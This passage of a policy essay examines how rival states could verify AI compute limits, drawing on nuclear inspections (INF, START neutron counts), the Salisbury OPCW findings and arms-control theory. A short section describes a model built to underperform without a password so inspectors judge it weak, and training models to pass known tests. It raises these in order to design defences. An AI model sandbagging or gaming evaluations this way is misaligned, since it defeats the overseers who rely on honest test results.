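These exercises provide much weaker evidence of how real rivals would behave, because accepting a doubtful result does not leave a country exposed and revealing a fictional secret does no harm. Bowen and colleagues call for more research on adversarial relationships and on cases where one side may be lying. Brunts expects trust to matter far more in such cases. At a workshop that Norway and the United Kingdom held for the United States and 12 states without nuclear weapons, delegates pointed out that players from other cultures and backgrounds might produce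 different results. They also thought that both sides of an inspection would want it to succeed, to protect their reputations. That seems right for a state that is complying, but a violator may prefer an inspection that ends in confusion.

The people who attend exercises also tend to believe in verification. The *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* from the IPNDV, a partnership of countries with and without nuclear weapons, reports that participants concluded that information barriers and related methods should make multinational monitoring of dismantlement possible, though tough challenges remain. Their judgment of the technical problems deserves weight, but it is poor evidence of what a suspicious defense ministry would accept.

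Computer simulations could help by running many more cases. *Gameful Simulations for Exploring Nuclear Arms Control Treaty Verification* describes a detailed model of a country's weapons program and a simpler turn-based game between inspectors and a host. Researchers can use the game to test many scenarios quickly, including cheating strategies that a diplomat might be reluctant to act out, but it can't show whether a government would believe the result.

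### Neutron counts between Washington and Moscow

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a Soviet missile called the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the United States worried that a closed SS-25 canister could conceal an SS-20. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, American negotiators argued that only the number of warheads distinguished the two missiles, since the SS-25 carried one and the SS-20 carried three. After considerable discussion, the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the fast neutrons coming from the canister.

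The inspectors compared their readings with benchmark measurements from a special inspection in the summer of 1989. They didn't have to open the canister, and they learned only a pattern of neutrons. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that these measurements were the only part of the treaty's verification system that dealt with the weapons' nuclear components, and calls the acceptance of such measurements a significant development.

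The question was also easy to answer, and the superpowers could agree on what a reading meant because honest mistakes were so unlikely. Suppose a single warhead gives 1,000 counts and three give 3,000. The standard deviations are about 32 and 55, so a dividing line at 1,700 is more than 20 standard deviations from either. By contrast, in the hypothetical compute test with a factor-of-two error, a threefold excess is only 1.6 standard deviations above the limit, and the test catches less than a quarter of such breaches.

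The next treaty, START I, signed in 1991, limited long-range weapons and also used neutron detectors. The two countries set up a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission to settle practical questions. Its detailed agreements specify a counting time of about 150 seconds, two detectors of a Sandia design, two stands, two Casio FX-120 calculators, and four manuals (two in English and two in Russian).

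In an agreed procedure, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission also settled the question that later divided the American and British teams. Before any measurement, both the inspectors and their escorts from the inspected country had the right to confirm that the equipment worked. The inspected side could partly disassemble the detectors to examine them, and the inspectors could then check them again. Neither side needed the other's permission or had to explain its suspicions. This was possible because a neutron detector is simple and contains no secret information when it arrives. Both sides could examine a sealed AI computer in the same way, but only until someone loads the weights.

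New START, which took effect in 2011, required even less. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes equipment that measures neutron levels to confirm that objects the host has declared non-nuclear are not warheads. When it was published, American inspectors had recently used the detectors in Russia for the first time.

Suppose the background gives 100 counts in one measurement, with a standard deviation of 10, and the alarm level is 140. A harmless object would set off the alarm in well under one in a thousand measurements, while an object that doubled the count would almost always do so. An honest host reveals nothing about its warheads, because the object being measured isn't one. The measurement could reveal warhead information only if the host's declaration were false.

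An AI agreement could borrow this idea by having a state let inspectors fully examine the models it declares to be small, instead of measuring its most valuable ones. The maker of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, for example, would lose relatively little from a full examination. These inspections would not rule out undeclared large models, but they could show that the models declared small were not actually large.

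Checks for absence are weak because a host can hide the signal. The National Nuclear Security Administration notes that because of shielding, a missing signal cannot prove that nuclear material is absent, though it can provide significant confidence. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a field trial that addressed this problem. UNIDIR modelled the procedures on New START and an earlier treaty on conventional forces, for a scenario in which states had agreed to remove all nuclear weapons from certain storage sites. The tests included radiation measurements with active sources, which send radiation into an object rather than relying on what it emits. The AI equivalent would be to query a model or train it further and observe how it responds, rather than only look in the weights for traces, which the maker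 could have erased.

New START supplemented neutron readings with data exchanges, exhibitions of new weapons, and satellite surveillance, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The system was still vulnerable to politics. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though nobody had shown that the detectors were unreliable.

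### The Salisbury samples

The closest parallel to a forensic finding about a model is the identification of the nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Britain identified it as a Novichok, one of a family of agents developed in the Soviet Union, and accused Russia. Britain then asked the OPCW to check the identification. OPCW inspectors collected blood and environmental samples and sent them to OPCW-approved laboratories.

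In a public summary that April, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and said it was very pure, but did not name it. The name and structure were in a classified report for member states. Neither the request nor the answer addressed who was responsible, so the finding could support Britain's accusation but not prove it.

Russia disputed the result within days. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found a different chemical in the samples, BZ, which incapacitates people and which he associated with Western armies. He also argued that the nerve agent was suspiciously intact, given that the samples were taken weeks after the attack. Russia had already objected that Britain was excluding it from the investigation.

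The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied that the BZ claim rested on a control sample. The organization had prepared this sample itself, adding a related chemical to check the laboratories' work, and it had nothing to do with Salisbury. Britain and its allies accepted the explanation, but Russia continued to reject the finding.

A similar argument could arise over the reference models in an AI inspection. If a reference model that was meant to fail did so and the result leaked, the examined state or its accuser could present it as the real model's result. Before the test, the secretariat could publish a hash of its list of reference models and their expected results. If a dispute arose, it could release the list, and anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that the secretariat had not invented the explanation afterwards.

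The OPCW's two tiers of reporting would be harder to copy in an AI agreement. More than 190 states belonged to the OPCW, including Russia, so the classified report kept the chemical's structure from the public but not from the accused or from rival governments. That was probably the right choice for a nerve agent. But if a report to every member of an AI agreement contained a model's architecture or exact training compute, it would reach the governments the maker most wanted to hide them from. The confidential report would therefore have to be limited too. Members might receive a bounded claim and the public a pass or fail, while the full analysis stayed behind the information barrier.

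### Conditions that went with acceptance

Washington and Moscow accepted these measurements without relying on mutual trust. They had agreed on the instrument, the procedure and each side's rights before anyone took a reading, and they could test the equipment themselves. Each side had its own missiles to protect and the other's to inspect, so an unreasonable rule could later be used against the side that had insisted on it. An AI agreement that allowed inspection of only one country's models would lack that restraint.

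The inspectors could also see the readings. A neutron count is coarse enough to show to a rival, and an inspector could work out the result with a pocket calculator. In Salisbury, member states could read the full report. A sealed AI computer would require a rival government to accept a pass based on data it was not allowed to see, which none of these cases did. The experience with information barriers comes from research projects and exercises between friendly countries.

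This is a reason to look for forensic measurements that are harmless enough to show, even if they reveal less about compliance than a full examination. An ancestry test might provide one. It could release the p-value for each pair of models instead of a colored light, so other states could judge the strength of the match themselves. They would still need some assurance that the test had used the real weights, but they would not also have to trust a decision about what counts as a match.

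The Salisbury case also suggests that success should not be judged by whether the accused state agrees. Russia had access to the full report and rejected its conclusion, so more detail would probably not have changed its position. The detail mattered more to governments outside the dispute that had to decide whom to believe. A pass or fail result without supporting detail would give them very little basis for that decision.

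## Whether rival AI powers would accept limited results

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often save money by agreeing on limits, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors look wherever they like, so fear of cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare. But such inspectors also discover the state's weaknesses. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. When no inspection can meet both conditions, the rivals make no deal, even if both would be better off with one.

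### How a barrier could make more agreements possible

Coe and Vaynman express the need for transparency as an inequality. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, a state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds before the next check, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheater can lose when the deal collapses, G is what it gains from success, and k is what the effort costs. (λ also appears on the left because, in this model, a success becomes known and ends the deal.)

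Suppose λ is 10 percent and, in any unit of value, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The right side is then 5, so monitoring has to catch at least 44 percent of secret efforts. If G rises to 80, the minimum rises to 67 percent. Rivals who think a secret AI model could bring a lasting advantage therefore need much closer monitoring than rivals who expect only a brief lead.

The need for security limits how high τ can be. If ordinary inspections reveal too much once they catch more than 50 percent of secret efforts, a deal is possible when G is 60 but not when it is 80. An information barrier that hid everything except the answer might raise the limit to 90 percent, which would make a deal possible in both cases.

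But the test behind the barrier also has to be accurate enough. The hypothetical compute test with a factor-of-two error catches 84 percent of tenfold breaches, which would be enough for either deal, but only 23 percent of threefold breaches, which would be too low for both. The test also works only on models that someone has found. If outsiders find half of all hidden models, the overall chance of catching a tenfold breach is 42 percent, just short of what even the easier deal requires.

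Some historical evidence suggests that a narrower inspection can rescue a negotiation. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept it either, because it would have exposed American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spies. In the second round, the United States proposed close inspection of a single production plant. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides now considered the risks acceptable.

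The sensor was probably only part of the explanation. Coe and Vaynman also report that Soviet leaders had come to believe their military opposed inspections mainly to hide its own bureaucracy and incompetence.

A state may also want to hide that it is weak. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some of its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and British ministers worried that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. A government that has fallen behind in AI might have similar worries. A check that reports only whether a model is under a compute limit would suit it, because a tiny model and one just below the limit get the same result.

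### Why AI is a hard case

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about technologies with both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is integrated into everything else a country does. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places large AI data centers somewhere in between. They are conspicuous industrial sites, but the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

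A finished model is harder to inspect than a data center because the file fits on a hard drive and the same weights can draft advertisements or analyze satellite photographs for an army. A limit on training compute applies to every model, so inspectors wouldn't need to determine how a model is used. But the more a country's economy and armed forces depend on a model, the more damage a careless examination could do. An information barrier addresses that problem but can't help anyone find a hidden file.

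Daley worries most that these difficulties reinforce one another. Fear of espionage leads a state to restrict what inspectors can see, so doubts about its compliance remain. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use those doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis can make this cycle worse, because a series of narrow compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival can store the reports and study them again years later with better tools.

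Daley proposes letting the examined state check what the monitoring equipment collected, kept and disclosed, instead of relying on a promise that inspectors will ignore everything else. He admits nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. A budget of bits limits how much the answers themselves reveal, but no agreement can stop a rival from combining those answers with data on power consumption, satellite images and hiring records.

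### Competing views on how much to report

Harack and colleagues, who are among the most optimistic, judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computations today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their plan combines special-purpose hardware in data centers with a jointly checked data center that runs private computations. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from published research and 18 expert interviews. They found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, but they expect states could circumvent the technical methods until much more research is done.

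The best argument for this approach is that software can delete what it examines. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that both sides can read a program in full and confirm that it transmits only the agreed answer, whereas a human inspector remembers whatever he sees. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated a system in which each participant keeps its data private. But they were cooperating, and none had the resources or motive of a hostile intelligence service. Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on today's commercial protections against the United States or China.

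These forecasts also mostly concern declared computers that are equipped for monitoring. Estimating the compute behind an undeclared model requires a forensic method that doesn't exist yet, and better hardware won't provide one.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the needs of the inspecting states first. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and the agreement would explicitly support each country's own efforts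 to check compliance. Taken to its logical end, this approach would have the secretariat pass everything it learned to both governments.

The case for such openness is that a government deciding whether its rival is secretly building a superintelligence will want to see the evidence for itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they consider this less dangerous than human extinction. Readers who agree will find it hard to object to such openness.

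However, leaks could weaken the agreement itself. If inspectors learned how to train a model with a tenth of the usual compute and passed the method on, a cheater could build a much more capable model without crossing the compute threshold. The draft tries to restrict research into more efficient methods, but it would be hard to restrict a rival's use of a method its inspectors had already seen.

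The disagreement may be partly about timing. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips so that fewer inspections are needed later, and MIRI also published Cankaya's sealed-room design, which releases only a short answer. A government that considered the danger urgent might accept intrusive inspectors now and replace them with machines once those were ready.

More modestly, a limited result can be treated as one piece of evidence among several. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: national intelligence, whistleblowers, interviews and three kinds of technical monitoring. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also recommends combining narrow technical claims with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Amodo has a commercial interest because it builds verification hardware, which makes its acceptance that hardware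 is not enough more persuasive.

Separate checks provide much stronger evidence together if they fail for different reasons. In the earlier example, a pass lowered a minister's estimate of the probability of a tenfold breach from 50 to 14 percent. If her intelligence agency also had a 60 percent chance of finding other signs of such a breach and found none, her estimate would fall to about 6 percent.

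This argument is weaker if the evidence is not independent, and it may not be. If the agency's suspicion prompted the examination, counting that suspicion again alongside the result would exaggerate the case against the examined state. Intelligence is also hard to show to others. Even so, combining sources seems the most realistic approach for the undeclared-model scenario, because the compute test is too weak to settle the matter and someone has to find the model before anyone can examine it.

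### Tests that neither side wants to show

An examined state has good reason to distrust a test that its rival wrote. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that appears to check a model's safety but actually checks whether the model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern. The rival could use the result to hide its vehicles from the examined state's surveillance. Letting the examined state read the test first would help protect it, but a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it.

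The inspecting state may also have secrets to protect. Harack notes that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons might contain dangerous information.

If a state built a model that performed poorly without a password, an inspector who lacked the password would conclude that the model was weak. A published compute test has a similar weakness, because a violator would learn from it which traces to erase.

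Part of the solution is for the examined state to commit to its weights before it sees the test, as in a zero-knowledge proof. Harack and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state likewise declare what a test is for and commit to its contents before learning how the other side would check that declaration. Neutral states could also read both the test and the model's code, though the rivals would have to agree on which states were neutral.

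This works best the first time, because once the examined state has seen a test, it can prepare its next model for it. Suppose the inspecting state has ten secret tests and draws two at random for each inspection. A violator that has prepared for five of them has a 22 percent chance (5/10 × 4/9) of facing only those tests. If the inspecting state discloses the tests after use and never repeats one, it will run out after five inspections. Either the agreement has to include funding for a steady supply of new tests, or the inspecting state has to keep some tests secret even after use, which brings back the examined state's original suspicion.

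A right to refuse a suspicious test would protect honest states, but dishonest ones would use it too. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. That would discourage stalling, but states may also refuse for reasons other than cheating. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and security offices in the 1990s because American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003.

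The same history explains why states might distrust a secretariat. Coe and Vaynman point out that a third party could in principle solve the problem by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state complied. In practice, a state may suspect that the third party will conceal a violation or that a rival's spies will infiltrate it. An information barrier reduces what the staff can leak because they never see the data. But the barrier could fail in the same way if a rival's spies compromised the equipment.

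### What a government could show its legislature

In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and as Daley notes, neither came from a seismologist. The two sides later agreed on a treaty that did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that would have required inspections.

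A president asking the Senate to approve an AI treaty would find it difficult to defend a bare verdict from a secretariat if nobody in the US government had seen the data. To cast doubt on the verdict, opponents would need only a plausible way to fool the machine that produced it. During the nuclear test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. That was physically possible, but they tended to assume that digging and hiding the cavity would be easy.

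The best way to get a rival to accept limited results is probably to publish evidence about the equipment that examines the model, since the evidence about the model itself has to stay secret. A government could show how often the equipment failed in trials, who tried to cheat it and what the government's own engineers checked. Daley proposes that both sides agree on which cheating methods to test and have separate groups repeat the trials. A panel that both sides trusted would keep the sensitive details secret and release the conclusions with their margins of error.

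Some of this work has begun. Amodo reports that the startup Lucid Computing has set up a rack of servers for a government-funded team to attack. The team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Publishing failures may be embarrassing, but a legislature has more reason to believe results from a team that is free to report them.

A government should also avoid promising certainty. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the American secretary of state, who said in 1988 testimony on the INF Treaty, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He argued that several layers of checks were good enough. Someone negotiating an AI agreement today would find it harder to make that argument, because no one has measured the error rate of a compute test.

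### From a fail to supervised access

In their basic model, Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never accuses an innocent state. They note that false accusations make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply. A failing result should therefore lead to an investigation rather than punishment, and each stage should release more information only if the previous stage left serious doubt.

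An agreement might set out steps like these in advance:

| Step | What happens | What the inspecting state learns | What could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat test | New machines examine the same file, if possible with a different method | Whether the fail was probably an error | The machines disagree, or no second method exists |
| Wider question | The barrier answers one more agreed question, such as whether compute exceeded ten times the limit or whether the training records match the weights | The rough size of the breach, or a flaw in the records | The examined state withholds the records |
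| Supervised access | A few inspectors, perhaps from neutral states, read selected records under guard | The inspectors' finding, and anything they remember and pass on | The examined state closes the site |
| Report to governments | The secretariat sends members the finding and its error rate | Grounds for a political decision | Members block the report or ignore it |

The repeat test is worth the most effort because it reveals almost none of the examined state's secrets. In the earlier example, 63 percent of models that failed were real violators. Repeating the same method would add almost no information, but if a second method has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, a second fail raises this to over 99 percent. A model that passes the second test still has a 22 percent chance of being a violator, which would justify asking the wider question.

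A second method also protects honest makers. If the secretariat examined 100 compliant models a year, each exactly at the limit, it would wrongly fail about one of them. If that fail alone led to supervised access, then about once a year an honest maker would have to open its records, and a rival could use false alarms to spy. Requiring two independent fails would reduce this to about once a century.

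The examined state can stop almost any of these steps because it controls the records and the building. The agreement can only deter it from doing so. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as more intrusive inspections or the loss of access to the other side's markets. A reasonable response to a refusal would be to start with the mildest of these and let the state offer another way to answer the question. If the state rejected every alternative, its claim that it was only protecting its secrets would be much weaker.

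The voting rules matter as much as the technology. If the United States and China both had to approve each step, either could block an investigation of itself. Alternatively, each step could begin automatically unless a large majority of members voted to stop it. Smaller states might like this rule, but the two leading powers would have to give up a veto on inspections of their most valuable technology.

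Delay helps a cheater as well. Daley points out that a system that detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. A forensic examination always comes after training. The agreement would therefore need short deadlines and might have to bar the examined state from using or copying the suspicious model during the investigation. Even a month's suspension could be very costly for an innocent company, so the accuser might have to pay compensation if the model proved compliant.

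### What Washington and Beijing have shown so far

The dialogue the two governments announced in September 2026 provides little evidence about whether they would accept limited results. None of the topics reported so far would require either government to trust an answer from a machine whose data it couldn't see. Trump's opposition to global regulation suggests that he would resist a powerful secretariat, but he could still accept a bilateral check by American and Chinese engineers.

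Earlier signs were discouraging. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues observed that lawmakers in each country seemed to be retreating from ambitious AI rules for fear of falling behind the other. They thought reliable verification could ease this fear, but the fear also makes each government less willing to expose anything to inspectors.

Some of the demand for verification now comes from industry. Amodo says that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research. A request for research funding does not mean that companies would consent to an inspection, and they may become less enthusiastic when inspectors want to examine the companies' own models.

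Research on warhead verification is weak evidence of what a government would accept. American laboratories have worked on information barriers since the 1990s, but no treaty has included one. Similar work in China would show that its scientists understood the problem, but its leaders still might not trust a barrier's results.

Each government's interests are a somewhat better guide, though they could change quickly. Daley expects advance warning of large training runs to appeal to both sides only if neither believes a small lead will become permanent. Otherwise, the leader gains from secrecy and only the follower wants monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Such a short lead would give Washington some reason to negotiate, unless it believed six months would be enough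 to win.

During the Cold War, the United States favored cooperative inspections partly because its open society already revealed so much to the more secretive Soviet Union. In AI, however, American companies may have more model secrets to lose from inspections than some of their Chinese competitors. OpenAI wouldn't disclose even the size of GPT-4, while the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download the weights of many of its Qwen models.

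A joint trial would be more informative than any of this. Daley suggests short rounds of testing could begin unofficially or in parallel national exercises. The two sides could start with models whose weights are already public, so that a leak would do no harm. They could include some whose makers had secretly exceeded an agreed limit. Each government would then have to decide how to respond to a failing result it believed was wrong.
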